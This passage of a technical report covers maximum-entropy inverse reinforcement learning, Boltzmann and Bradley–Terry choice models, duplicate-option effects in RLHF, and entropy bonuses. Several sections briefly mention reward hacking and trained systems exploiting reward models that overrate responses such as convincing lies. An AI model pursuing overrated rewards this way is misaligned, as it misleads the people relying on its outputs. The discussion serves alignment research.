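The 2010 paper also extends Grünwald and Dawid's worst-case argument to sequences of decisions. If a forecaster knows the transition probabilities and the average features, and predicts each action from what has happened so far, the maximum-causal-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss. The 2008 treatment of random outcomes lacks this guarantee. Many later systems replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching justification no longer applies to these systems, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

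### Uncertainty about behaviour and uncertainty about rewards

The method maximises the entropy of behaviour. It picks the least committed distribution over paths, or over actions in the causal version, and the reward weights are a by-product of the constraints. Snoswell and colleagues describe it in their abstract as a way "to find a most non-committal reward function" that fits the demonstrations, which is a misreading if taken literally.

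The weights specify a single reward function. The commuter's −0.83 has no range around it, and it implies that two left turns are exactly twice as bad as one. As with the spinner, the estimate doesn't account for sample size. Representing uncertainty about the commuter's goals requires a distribution over reward functions, which Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning provides. That method needs a prior over rewards, and Gleave and Toyer report that it has been hard to scale beyond simple environments.

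In an early abstract, also titled *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey made the weaker claim that the method's policies earn nearly as much as the expert "even when that exact reward function is unrecoverable". That is enough for imitating someone in familiar conditions. In alignment, we usually want to know how the person would want a system to behave in new conditions, which depends on which reward function is correct.

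### The rewards that remain possible

Suppose an observer knows an agent's policy exactly, along with the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature τ, and knows that the agent follows the soft Bellman equations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), work out exactly which reward functions remain possible. They are all the functions of the form

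R(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Each choice of v gives a different reward function with the same optimal policy, and v turns out to be that policy's value function. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and so n numbers stay free.

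For example, suppose an agent moves between a kitchen and a hall, and at each step stays or leaves with equal probability. Let γ = 0.9 and τ = 1. If v is zero everywhere, every action has a reward of −0.69, so the agent is indifferent between them. If v is 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall, the agent receives 9.31 for leaving the kitchen and 0.31 for staying there, and −9.69 for leaving the hall and −0.69 for staying there. Both reward functions produce the same behaviour, because the extra reward for leaving the kitchen is offset by lower rewards in the hall afterwards.

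If someone installs a revolving door that returns the agent to the kitchen whenever it tries to leave, the agent still tries to leave half the time under the first reward function, but more than 99.9% of the time under the second. A developer who had picked the wrong function would have seen no sign of the mistake until the door changed.

Observing the agent in both settings would determine its reward up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues prove this for two policies that share a reward but are observed under different discount factors or sufficiently different transition probabilities. If the two settings are too similar, though, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

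Even this result depends heavily on the model of the agent. A perfectly rational agent's policy shows only which action is best, but under the soft Bellman equations, the frequencies of actions also show how much better it is. An action that the agent takes three times as often as another must be better by τ ln 3, or 1.1 units at a temperature of 1. Most of the information about the size of preferences therefore comes from apparent mistakes, and this information is only as good as the theory of how people make them. The taxi study instead got definite weights by using only 22 features for a network of hundreds of thousands of road segments, which ruled out in advance most of the reward functions that Cao and colleagues' formula would allow.

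### Random shocks

Economists reached the same equations from an assumption about how people choose. In John Rust's model from the 1980s, each action a has a shock εₐ that makes it more or less attractive at that moment, and the person knows these shocks but the observer doesn't. In state s, the person chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) + εₐ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami et al., 2021) proves that Rust's method and maximum-causal-entropy inference are equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

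The proof requires the shocks to be independent and to follow one particular bell-like curve, the type I extreme-value distribution, under which the probability that a shock is below ε is exp(−e^(−ε)). The person picks action a if every other action b has a shock below ε + Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), where ε is the shock to a. Multiplying these probabilities together and averaging over ε gives

∫ e^(−ε) exp(−C e^(−ε)) dε = 1/C, where C = Σ exp(Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)),

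and the sum includes a itself. Since 1/C equals exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), the result is the Boltzmann model.

The inferred rewards depend on the assumed distribution of the random shocks. Suppose people choose a dangerous option over a safe one once in 3,000 times. Extreme-value shocks imply that the dangerous option is worse by about 8 units, while normally distributed shocks of the same spread imply about 6.2. The two distributions predict similar probabilities for everyday choices but differ more for rare ones, which carry most of the information about serious harms.

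On Rust's reading, the model is a claim that people maximise a reward plus independent shocks with a certain distribution. This claim may be false, and observers can test it against people's choices. On the maximum-entropy reading, the model is a default for predicting actions when one knows only some averages, not a claim about how people decide. The worst-case argument supports it as a forecast. But on this reading θ is a set of Lagrange multipliers, and the argument doesn't show that they describe what the person wants. Gleave and Toyer write that the similarity to the ordinary Bellman equations makes it "(somewhat) justified" to interpret them as reward weights. Anyone who trains an AI system on the inferred reward as an account of what people value needs the claim about people, not just the modelling default.

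The two readings also imply different responses to unusual choices. If the commuter takes the third route by random mistake, as Gleave and Toyer's account of the entropy bonus suggests, a navigation system helps her by always choosing the first. If her choice reflects a shock, she had a reason to go that way on those days, and the same system gives her a route she doesn't want one day in four. Both readings give the same probabilities, so we cannot tell from her record of routes which is right.

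### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The same equations can help with a different problem, which is to judge whether an AI system is pursuing a goal at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Let π be the system's policy, U a reward function that stands for the proposed goal, and π_β the policy that the soft Bellman equations give for the reward βU. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness is

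MEG(π, U) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a|s) − log(1/k))],

where k is the number of actions, the sum runs over the system's decisions and the average is over its actual behaviour. The score is the improvement in log loss over guessing at random. Allowing every β covers agents of every level of competence, and it means that doubling all the rewards leaves the score unchanged.

For example, a mouse can move left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β predicts the same 80%, and the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. So does a mouse that always avoids it, because avoidance is just as predictable. If the goal is unknown, the score is the highest that any reward function in a chosen class achieves.

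MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a 4-by-10 gridworld where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. They varied the number of goal squares from one to four, found an optimal policy for each case, and scored it against both the true reward and the best-fitting reward that a neural network could find.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best-fitting reward |
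|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies then do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. The best-fitting reward keeps a high score because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal of only those squares predicts this better. The measure therefore assigns the agent a narrower goal than the one its policy was built to achieve. The best-fitting reward should always score at least as well as the true one. It doesn't in the first row, so the search, which guarantees only a lower bound, must have missed the best answer.

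In another experiment, the agent acted at random some of the time. When 10% of its actions were random, the best-fitting reward scored 26.1 and the environment's own reward only 2.4. At 90%, both scores were below 0.1.

The measure scores predictions of behaviour by log loss, so the worst-case defence fits it better than it fits inferring rewards from behaviour. Its weakness is that the score depends on how the possible actions are described. Suppose an observer counts three ways of moving away from the cheese as separate actions, and the mouse uses them equally often. A random guess now gives each of the four actions a probability of ¼, and the mouse's score rises from 0.19 to 0.67 although its behaviour is the same.

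The class of goals matters even more. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the class includes goals about the system's own actions. Scoring a language model on how well it pursues the goal of producing the text it produces would therefore reveal little. Leaving out the variable that a system actually optimises can make its score misleadingly low. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if an early difference takes them to different parts of the environment.

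In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that no such measure can be objective, and that it indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask how one could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. They add that the calculation can become intractable when several agents respond to one another, as when two mice race for the same cheese. They are right that the score depends on the model, but it can still be useful for comparing two versions of a system on the same variables. MacDermott and colleagues treat it as a measure of evidence, so a low score does not rule out a goal.

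### Inferring the rewards of language models

Developers often train language models using a learned reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate a response. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) recommends using inverse reinforcement learning to probe these reward models, which are otherwise opaque. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) describes a test in which the true reward is known. The experimenters trained a reward model to score the toxicity of comments, used it to fine-tune language models, inferred a reward function from the fine-tuned models, and compared that function with the original reward model. *IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to detect and reduce reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores in ways its developers did not intend.

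Researchers with access to a language model can read its probabilities exactly, which they cannot do for taxi drivers. Cao and colleagues' result still applies, and for text it leaves one free number for every partial response. Without discounting, these numbers cancel in the total reward for a complete response, except for one constant per prompt. If one response to a prompt is twice as probable as another, its total reward must be higher by τ ln 2. But this assumes that all responses would be equally probable without rewards, which is plainly wrong for a model that first learned to imitate human writing. Under that assumption, an unusual turn of phrase would count as something the model had learned to avoid.

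*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to infer rewards. A language model proposes reward functions written as computer code, and an evolutionary search improves their fit to an expert's behaviour. In tests on simulated robots, gridworld tasks and Android phone tasks, the resulting rewards trained strong policies. A person can read the code and notice if it rewards the wrong thing, which is much harder with a neural network. The ambiguity remains, however, because many programs fit the same behaviour. Which of them the search finds depends partly on the kinds of program the language model tends to write, and this tendency acts as an undeclared base measure over rewards.

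## What counts as a distinct option in models of human choice

A commuter can travel by train or by bus and finds them equally good. The Boltzmann model, in which people choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled reward, gives the train a probability of ½. The bus company then paints half of its red buses blue. If someone lists red buses and blue buses as separate options, the model gives the train a probability of ⅓. The commuter doesn't care about colour, so the prediction has changed only because the buses are now listed as two options instead of one.

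The assumption responsible is independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ratio of two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is available. In the Boltzmann model with temperature τ, that ratio is

P(train) / P(red bus) = exp((R(train) − R(red bus))/τ),

which doesn't mention any other option. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce made this assumption an axiom of choice in 1959, and the economist Gérard Debreu drew attention to the trouble with duplicates a year later.

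Economists who derive the Boltzmann model from random shocks to utility assume that the shocks to different options are independent. That is false for two colours of bus, because a commuter who wants to take a bus that day will be happy with either colour. On the maximum-entropy reading, the problem is the base measure, which gives every listed option equal weight. Weights of ½ for the train and ¼ for each bus colour restore the sensible answer, but choosing them requires already knowing that the commuter ignores colour.

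### Many paths to the same place

When the options are movements, many are near-duplicates, since someone walking round a table can vary every step by a centimetre. This affects what a robot infers from watching. Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that a person has no preference between the two sides of the table or that the left side is worth 1 extra unit of reward to them. With one path on each side and a temperature of 1, seeing the person pass on the left raises the probability of a preference from 50% to 59%.

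Now suppose the robot's list contains one path on the left and 100 almost identical paths on the right. If the person takes a right-hand path, the probability that they prefer that side rises only to 50.2%. If they go left, the probability that they prefer the left rises to 73%. The robot learns almost nothing when the person goes right and too much when they go left, although the person faced the same decision as before.

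Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed dividing each path's weight by the amount of similar competition:

p(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / Σ s(path, path′),

where the sum runs over all available paths, including the path itself. The similarity s is highest for two paths with the same features, such as length or distance from an obstacle, and falls along a bell curve as their features diverge. Suppose there is one path on the left and three on the right that count as identical. The left-hand path has a sum of 1 and the others have sums of 3. If all four are equally good, the left-hand path gets a probability of ½ and the others get 1/6 each.

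To test the similarity-weighted model, the researchers asked people online to pick a path round an obstacle on a grid. A control group of 40 chose between one good path on the left and its mirror image on the right, and 47.5% went left. Another 37 people saw two extra right-hand paths of the same length, and 41% of them went left. The Boltzmann model predicted 23% and the similarity-weighted model 47.5%. Only the Boltzmann prediction differed significantly from the result, but that test treats the control group's 47.5% as exact. Allowing for sampling error in both groups gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the Boltzmann prediction, so the study favours similarity weighting but is not conclusive.

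The effect on inference is less clear. In simulations, each model inferred rewards better when the simulated people followed it. Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a mug. Similarity weighting gave more consistent inferences than the Boltzmann model in two of the three tasks when the researchers used one demonstration at a time and small samples of alternative paths. The Boltzmann model was more consistent when they pooled all 12 demonstrations. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so these comparisons can't show which model was more accurate.

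Researchers using the model must also choose how to measure similarity. In the online study, they set it by hand, counting the right-hand paths as identical to each other and the left-hand one as different. If length were the only feature, all four paths would be identical and the left-hand one would have a probability of ¼, as in the Boltzmann model. If the features recorded every square and the bell curve were very narrow, all four would be distinct and the probability would again be ¼. A similarity of about 0.63 between the right-hand paths, where 1 means identical, would have matched the observed 41%. Researchers could therefore estimate similarity from people's choices, but they might need new data for each kind of task.

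### Comparing two responses at a time

Developers of language models mostly avoid long lists. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a reward model to their picks. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(x beats y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))).

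This is the Boltzmann model for two options at temperature 1. Training adjusts r to make the recorded picks as probable as possible.

A Boltzmann model can rank two kinds of response differently depending on how many of each kind people choose from. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 60% of people like one kind of response and 40% like another. When people compare one response of each kind, the popular kind wins 60% of the time, and its fitted reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. When they choose from two responses of the popular kind and one of the other, the 60% split evenly between the popular two, so each gets 30% of the picks and the third response gets 40%. A model fitted to these picks gives the unpopular kind a reward that is higher by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29.

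The same reversal appeared in an experiment with a real reward model, trained on answers to whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 stood in for human judges and picked its own answers, which were more informative than GPT-3.5's, about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs identified the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases, while one trained on picks from three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer did worse than chance. The experiment covered a single prompt and used no human judges, but the way the picks were split explains the result. The three GPT-4 answers received about 23% of the picks each, and the GPT-3.5 answer received about 30%.

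Even when people compare only two responses at a time, the number of ways to phrase an idea affects the result if developers then use the comparisons to spread probability over every possible response. One method trains a language model so that the relative probabilities of two responses match how often people prefer each. If 60% of people prefer one idea to another, each phrasing of the preferred idea ends up 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the other. If there are 10 ways to phrase the preferred idea and 100 ways to phrase the other, the preferred idea gets only 15/115 of the total probability, or 13%. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because there are more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one.

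### People who disagree

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that enough comparisons recover the true rewards if everyone's choices follow a single Bradley–Terry model. Near-duplicate options then don't distort the estimated rewards, but they do when people have different tastes, even if each comparison involves only two options.

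The fitted Bradley–Terry model can be treated as a maximum-entropy distribution. Its win probabilities have the greatest entropy of any that match each response's average win rate against the others in the data. But those averages depend on which responses someone put in the data.

Suppose annotators compare three descriptions of Paris, about romance, art and food. Romance beats art 60% of the time, romance and food tie, and art beats food 65% of the time, which can happen if annotators' tastes differ. The average win rates are 55% for romance, 52.5% for art and 42.5% for food. Adding a second description of food that is almost the same as the first lowers romance's average to 53.3% and raises art's to 56.7%, so art gets the highest reward although nobody's tastes have changed.

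Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fitting method has this flaw. In their experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator, and adding near-copies moved the highest reward from romance to art. Their repair weights each response by the share of all possible responses closer to it than to any other response in the data. With these weights, adding near-copies barely changed the rewards. As with paths, someone still has to decide how to measure closeness, and the researchers note that other weightings could also work.

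Adding an option can change which of the existing options a system chooses, even when the new option isn't a duplicate. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a system trained on pooled preferences almost always chose the majority's favourite of two options. After the experimenters added a third, the system almost always chose the less popular of the original two.

Pooling also hides how strongly people feel. If 85% of annotators prefer x by 1 unit and 15% prefer y by 10 units, x wins 62% of the comparisons. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons puts x ahead by 0.5 units, although y is ahead by 0.65 units on average. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with just two annotators and two responses, no method can always recover the average reward, however many comparisons it has. Even the average makes sense only if a unit represents the same strength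 of preference for every annotator.

According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), developers need rankings of at least three responses to identify different types of annotator. But longer lists bring back the red-bus problem unless developers also drop the assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that standard reward learning can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing different people's interests against each other.

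### The temperature of human choices

Models of human choice often use the inverse of the temperature, β = 1/τ, called the rationality parameter. Choices reveal only differences in reward divided by the temperature, so getting a single, constant temperature wrong rescales all the inferred rewards without changing their order. The rescaling does change how much weight the rewards carry relative to any penalty for departing from a reference model.

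A temperature that varies causes more serious errors. Suppose accuracy is worth 2 units and politeness 1, but annotators find accuracy harder to judge, so their temperature is 4 for accuracy and 1 for politeness. They then prefer accurate responses to inaccurate ones 62% of the time, and polite responses to rude ones 73% of the time. A reward model fitted with a temperature of 1 throughout gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 and politeness a weight of 1, so it scores a polite but inaccurate response above a rude but accurate one.

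*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β depend on the state a person is in. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β so that comparisons likely to reflect cognitive bias count for less. Both approaches need outside evidence about where people judge badly, because a win rate of 62% could come from careful judges when the options differ slightly or from careless judges when they differ a lot.

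### When people don't follow the model

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified which mistaken assumptions about human behaviour still lead to a correct inferred reward. If the reward must rank all policies correctly, both the Boltzmann model and the maximum-causal-entropy model tolerate a wrong temperature but no other error about how people choose. If the reward only needs to give the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who takes the best actions most often and every action with some nonzero probability. Neither model tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under this weaker standard.

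Skalse and Abate's follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that arbitrarily small mistakes about the policy, the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

The kitchen and the hall from the last section show how this can happen. Indifference between the two rooms is consistent with any reward function of the form v(s) − γv(s′) plus a constant, where s′ is the room the agent enters next. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.90, but an observer assumes 0.91 and picks a function with v = 1,000 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall. If a system is trained on this function with the correct discount factor, the mismatch acts as a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units each time it enters the kitchen. With v = 10, the penalty would be only 0.1, so an observer who favoured small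 rewards would be much safer. The theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show how often such large errors occur. The researchers suggest that restricting the possible rewards may help.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) gave simulated people known rewards and biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence in their control over events. Inferring the rewards as if these people followed the Boltzmann model could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small nearby reward without looking far enough ahead to notice a larger one. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice is evidence that the larger reward is worth little to them. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough to infer the rewards much better.

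Biases can even help reveal a person's goals to an observer who understands those biases. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, and their behavior revealed only 0.004 nats of information about their rewards. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and their behavior revealed 0.70 nats.

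In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) tested the Boltzmann model on records of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Although the game's goal was known, the model predicted players' actions no better than chance in any of three kitchens. Laidlaw and Dragan attribute this to people's habits. If someone takes a longer route to work four days running, the model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth, because it treats each day's error as independent.

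Their alternative treats a whole policy as the option that a person chooses:

p(π) ∝ μ(π) exp(βJ(π)),

where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward and μ is the base measure. Each observed action then changes the probabilities of the policies. This predicted players almost as well as a model trained on records of other people's games.

Choosing the base measure requires an assumption about how habitual people are before anyone observes them, which Laidlaw and Dragan set with a parameter α. If two routes are equally good and someone has taken the first for four days, the probability that they take it again is 95% with α = 0.2, 83% with α = 1 and 58% with α = 10. They used 0.2, partly because low values make past actions more informative.

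### Known win rates, chosen lists

The first of this report's three questions has a mixed answer here. With enough comparisons, developers know the win rates that serve as constraints, but they assume that a single reward function and a single temperature produced those rates.

For the base measure, the two responses in a comparison have a real symmetry if annotators don't favour whichever comes first. No such symmetry determines which responses go into the data or how finely a programmer divides up the paths round a table. Those choices are usually made for convenience, and the similarity-based repairs replace them with a choice of features and distances.

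The worst-case defence suits a reward model when it is used to predict people's choices, because developers train it to minimise log loss on those choices. But they then use it to train a system to produce high-scoring responses. Good average predictions give little protection at that stage, because the system can learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates, even if they rarely appeared in the comparisons.

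## Entropy bonuses for exploration and robustness

Developers train a system to score highly on a reward function, which they either write by hand or infer from people's choices. Many add an entropy bonus, which is extra reward for acting less predictably. They hope this will make the system try more options during training and cope better if conditions change or the reward function is slightly wrong. Protection against a wrong reward function would be valuable for alignment.

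### Random actions, even coverage and information

"Maximum-entropy exploration" can mean acting at random, covering all states evenly or looking for information. Suppose a robot in a long corridor steps left or right with equal probability. Its policy has the greatest possible entropy, but its steps mostly cancel out, so after 100 steps it is on average only about 8 squares from where it started.

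To visit every square equally often, the robot has to walk steadily to one end and back, so its actions are highly predictable. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) gives an algorithm for finding policies that visit states evenly. It estimates the share of time d(s) that the agent spends in each state, and gives each state a reward of −log d(s) − 1, which is the rate at which the entropy of d rises as d(s) increases. The robot therefore gets 2.3 units more reward in a square where it spends 1% of its time than in one where it spends 10%. The algorithm then finds a policy that does well on this reward, adds it to a mix of earlier policies, and repeats.

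A robot looking for information goes wherever it expects the entropy of its beliefs to fall most. It would open a closed cupboard once and move on, whereas a robot seeking even coverage would keep returning to it. Coverage also depends on what counts as a state. If the corridor has a screen of random static and the robot's camera records every pattern as a new state, the robot can cover more states by watching the screen than by walking, although it learns nothing from the static.

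Entropy bonuses usually reward random actions. The agent maximises

E[Σ γ^t (R(s_t, a_t) + τ H(π(·|s_t)))],

where H(π(·|s_t)) is the entropy of its choice of action in the current state and τ is the temperature. The solution is

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/τ),

where Q(s, a), which comes from the soft Bellman equations, is the value of an action including all future bonuses. The agent therefore prefers states in which it will be able to act at random without losing much reward.

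Soft actor-critic, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, became the standard algorithm of this kind for robots with continuous actions. One neural network, the critic, learns Q, and another, the actor, produces a bell curve over actions. Training the actor reduces the relative entropy between this curve and the Boltzmann solution. But *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) notes that most recent work on robot control uses methods without the maximum-entropy objective, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

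### Which reward errors the bonus protects against

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that an entropy-regularised agent maximises its reward in the worst case over a certain set of reward functions. For a single decision with a finite list of actions, the set contains every function of the form

R̃(a) = R(a) + τ u(a), where Σ exp(−u(a)) ≤ 1.

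An adversary who sees the policy π and picks u to minimise the agent's expected reward will choose u(a) = −log π(a), for the same reason that a forecaster minimises expected log loss by reporting the true probabilities. This u adds τH(π) to the expected reward. The worst-case expected reward is therefore the ordinary expected reward plus the entropy bonus, which is the objective the agent maximises.

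In an example from the paper, action A earns 2 and action B earns 1. At a temperature of 1, the agent chooses A 73% of the time. The worst the adversary can do is make both actions worth 2.31, so the agent's expected reward is at least 2.31. An agent that always chose A would be guaranteed only 2, because the adversary could leave A's reward almost unchanged and make B's far higher.

However, if any u(a) is negative, the terms exp(−u(a)) add up to more than 1. Every reward function in the set therefore gives every action at least as much reward as the training function does. This protects the agent if it has underrated an action, for example if B turns out to be worth 10. Alignment researchers mostly worry about reward functions that overrate an action, as when a reward model gives a high score to a convincing lie. If A is such a lie and its true value is −10, the agent still chooses A 73%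 of the time, for an expected true reward of −7.0, compared with −4.5 for choosing by coin toss.

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which action is best, and adding just over 12 to both true rewards brings them into the set. But in the original units the guarantee is then only −9.7, and no policy could do worse than −10. Eysenbach and Levine's first statement of the theorem allows for rewards "not too much smaller than the original reward function", but any such allowance weakens the guarantee in the same way.

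Raising the temperature shrinks the set, so it doesn't help. If the training reward underrates A and B by the same amount, the set contains the true reward function only if that amount is at least τ ln 2, which is 0.69 units at a temperature of 1 and 6.9 at a temperature of 10.

Eysenbach and Levine's main result concerns changes in how the world responds to actions. It requires training on a different, more pessimistic reward function, but their experiments suggest that ordinary entropy bonuses help too. In one, agents trained with and without an entropy bonus controlled a simulated robot that had to put a peg in a hole, and the experimenters moved the hole in the worst direction they could find. When the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the agent trained with the bonus still succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the hole. Neither agent succeeded when the hole moved further.

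Their test of robustness to reward errors is less informative, because it measured roughly what the entropy-regularised agent was trained to maximise. Only that agent achieved a high worst-case reward on four control tasks, but the worst-case reward is calculated as R − log π, and its average is the expected reward plus the entropy.

A designer who can list the plausible reward functions could use the theorem differently, by making the training reward low enough that all of them fall within the set. Eysenbach and Levine tried this on ten small problems, each with five actions and five candidate reward functions. The method achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing at random. The protection then depends on the list, so the guarantee may not hold if the true reward function isn't on it.

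### Rescaling the actions

Suppose an agent controls an engine and earns the same reward at every throttle setting from 0 to 1. With an entropy bonus, it chooses the throttle uniformly at random, so it runs the engine above half throttle 50% of the time. If the programmer instead has the agent choose the square of the throttle, keeping the engine and reward the same, the agent chooses the square uniformly at random and runs the engine above half throttle 75% of the time.

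Replacing a variable x by y changes the entropy by the average of log|dy/dx|, as with the factory's cubes. Describing the action by y instead of x therefore has the same effect as adding τ log|dy/dx| to the reward. For the squared throttle, this term is τ log(2x). At a temperature of τ = 1, it adds 0.69 to the reward for full throttle and subtracts 1.61 from the reward for a throttle of 0.1.

Even a change of units can matter, because it adds a constant to the entropy bonus at every step. Steering uniformly at random has an entropy of 0.69 nats if the steering command runs from −1 to 1, but −1.61 nats if the same command is rescaled to run from −0.1 to 0.1. When the task can end early, the bonus gives the agent a reason to prolong it on the wider scale and to cut it short on the narrower one.

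Later versions of soft actor-critic adjust the temperature automatically to keep the policy's entropy at a target, usually −1 nat for each dimension of the action. A uniform distribution with this entropy is 1/e, or about 0.37, wide. That is 18% of the range for actions between −1 and 1, but only 0.37% if the same actions are rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Programmers usually rescale every action to the range from −1 to 1, but they also choose the physical limits that −1 and 1 represent. If they double the maximum torque of a motor, the same target requires twice the spread of torques.

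Zhang and colleagues show how the width of a range can mislead an agent. In their example, the agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. Negative numbers lead to a good state and positive numbers to a bad one, and the agent then picks again. In the good state, numbers from −0.1 to 0.1 earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1.

The plan with the highest reward is to go to the good state and choose actions carefully there. At a temperature of 1, the agent can get an entropy bonus of 0.69 in the bad state by acting completely at random, but at most −1.61 in the good state, where it has to keep to a tenth of the range. With these bonuses, the good state is worth about −0.6 and the bad state about −0.3, so the optimal entropy-regularised policy goes to the bad state almost 60% of the time. In the experiment, soft actor-critic settled on actions that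 led to the bad state, while PPO found the good one.

If a programmer relabelled the good state's actions so that the same safe actions ran from −0.5 to 0.5, the good state would be worth about 1, and the optimal policy would go there about 78% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that adding states of this kind to any decision problem with continuous actions can make the entropy-regularised optimum as bad as the worst possible policy, without changing which policy is best when there is no bonus. The theorem doesn't show how often real tasks have this structure, but their experiments suggest that some do. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better on three other tasks, including one in which PPO got stuck behind a wall. When they turned off the bonus wherever it distorted the values most, soft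 actor-critic improved on the vehicle and the quadrotor, which is good evidence that the bonus had caused its poor performance on those two tasks.

### Counting paths

When an agent builds something step by step, an entropy bonus favours objects that it can build in more ways. Suppose an agent makes pizzas by adding three toppings one at a time, and only two pizzas are on the menu. It can make a pizza with three portions of ham in only one way, but it can add ham, olives and peppers in six different orders. If both pizzas earn the same reward, the agent gives all seven sequences equal probability, so it makes the mixed pizza 6/7 of the time.

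In 2021 Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced generative flow networks, which learn to build each object x with probability proportional to a positive score G(x). They pointed out that an entropy-regularised agent with reward log G(x) and temperature 1 instead builds x with probability proportional to n(x)G(x), where n(x) is the number of paths to x. This difference matters to chemists who want a varied set of promising molecules.

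*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov et al., 2023) proves that extra rewards during construction can correct this. The rewards are defined using a random process that takes a finished object apart one piece at a time. P_B(s|s′) is the probability that removing a piece from s′ leaves s. When the agent builds s′ from s, it receives an extra reward of log P_B(s|s′).

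If each topping on the mixed pizza is equally likely to come off next, each of the six orders has probability ⅓ × ½ × 1 = 1/6. Each path to the mixed pizza therefore receives extra rewards that total log(1/6), which gives the six paths together the same weight as the single path to the ham pizza. The agent now makes each pizza half the time. Any other rule for taking objects apart would also work, because the probabilities of all the paths to an object add up to 1.

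In a molecule-building test, Tiapkin and colleagues' method found more distinct high-scoring molecules than three established ways of training flow networks. Before scoring, the correction gives equal weight to every finished object rather than to every path. Someone still has to decide which objects are distinct, for example whether a pizza with ham on the left is different from one with ham on the right.

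### Entropy collapse in language models

A language model writes from left to right, so there is only one path to each text. But many texts can express the same idea, so an entropy bonus can favour ideas with more phrasings. Developers have been interested in such bonuses because language models lose entropy quickly during reasoning training, in which a model attempts maths or coding problems and an automatic checker rewards correct answers. Researchers usually measure the average entropy of the model's choice of its next token (a word or part of a word).

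Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and no entropy bonus. Over 2,400 training steps, 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200. The relationship between entropy H and accuracy closely fitted the curve

accuracy = −a exp(H) + b,

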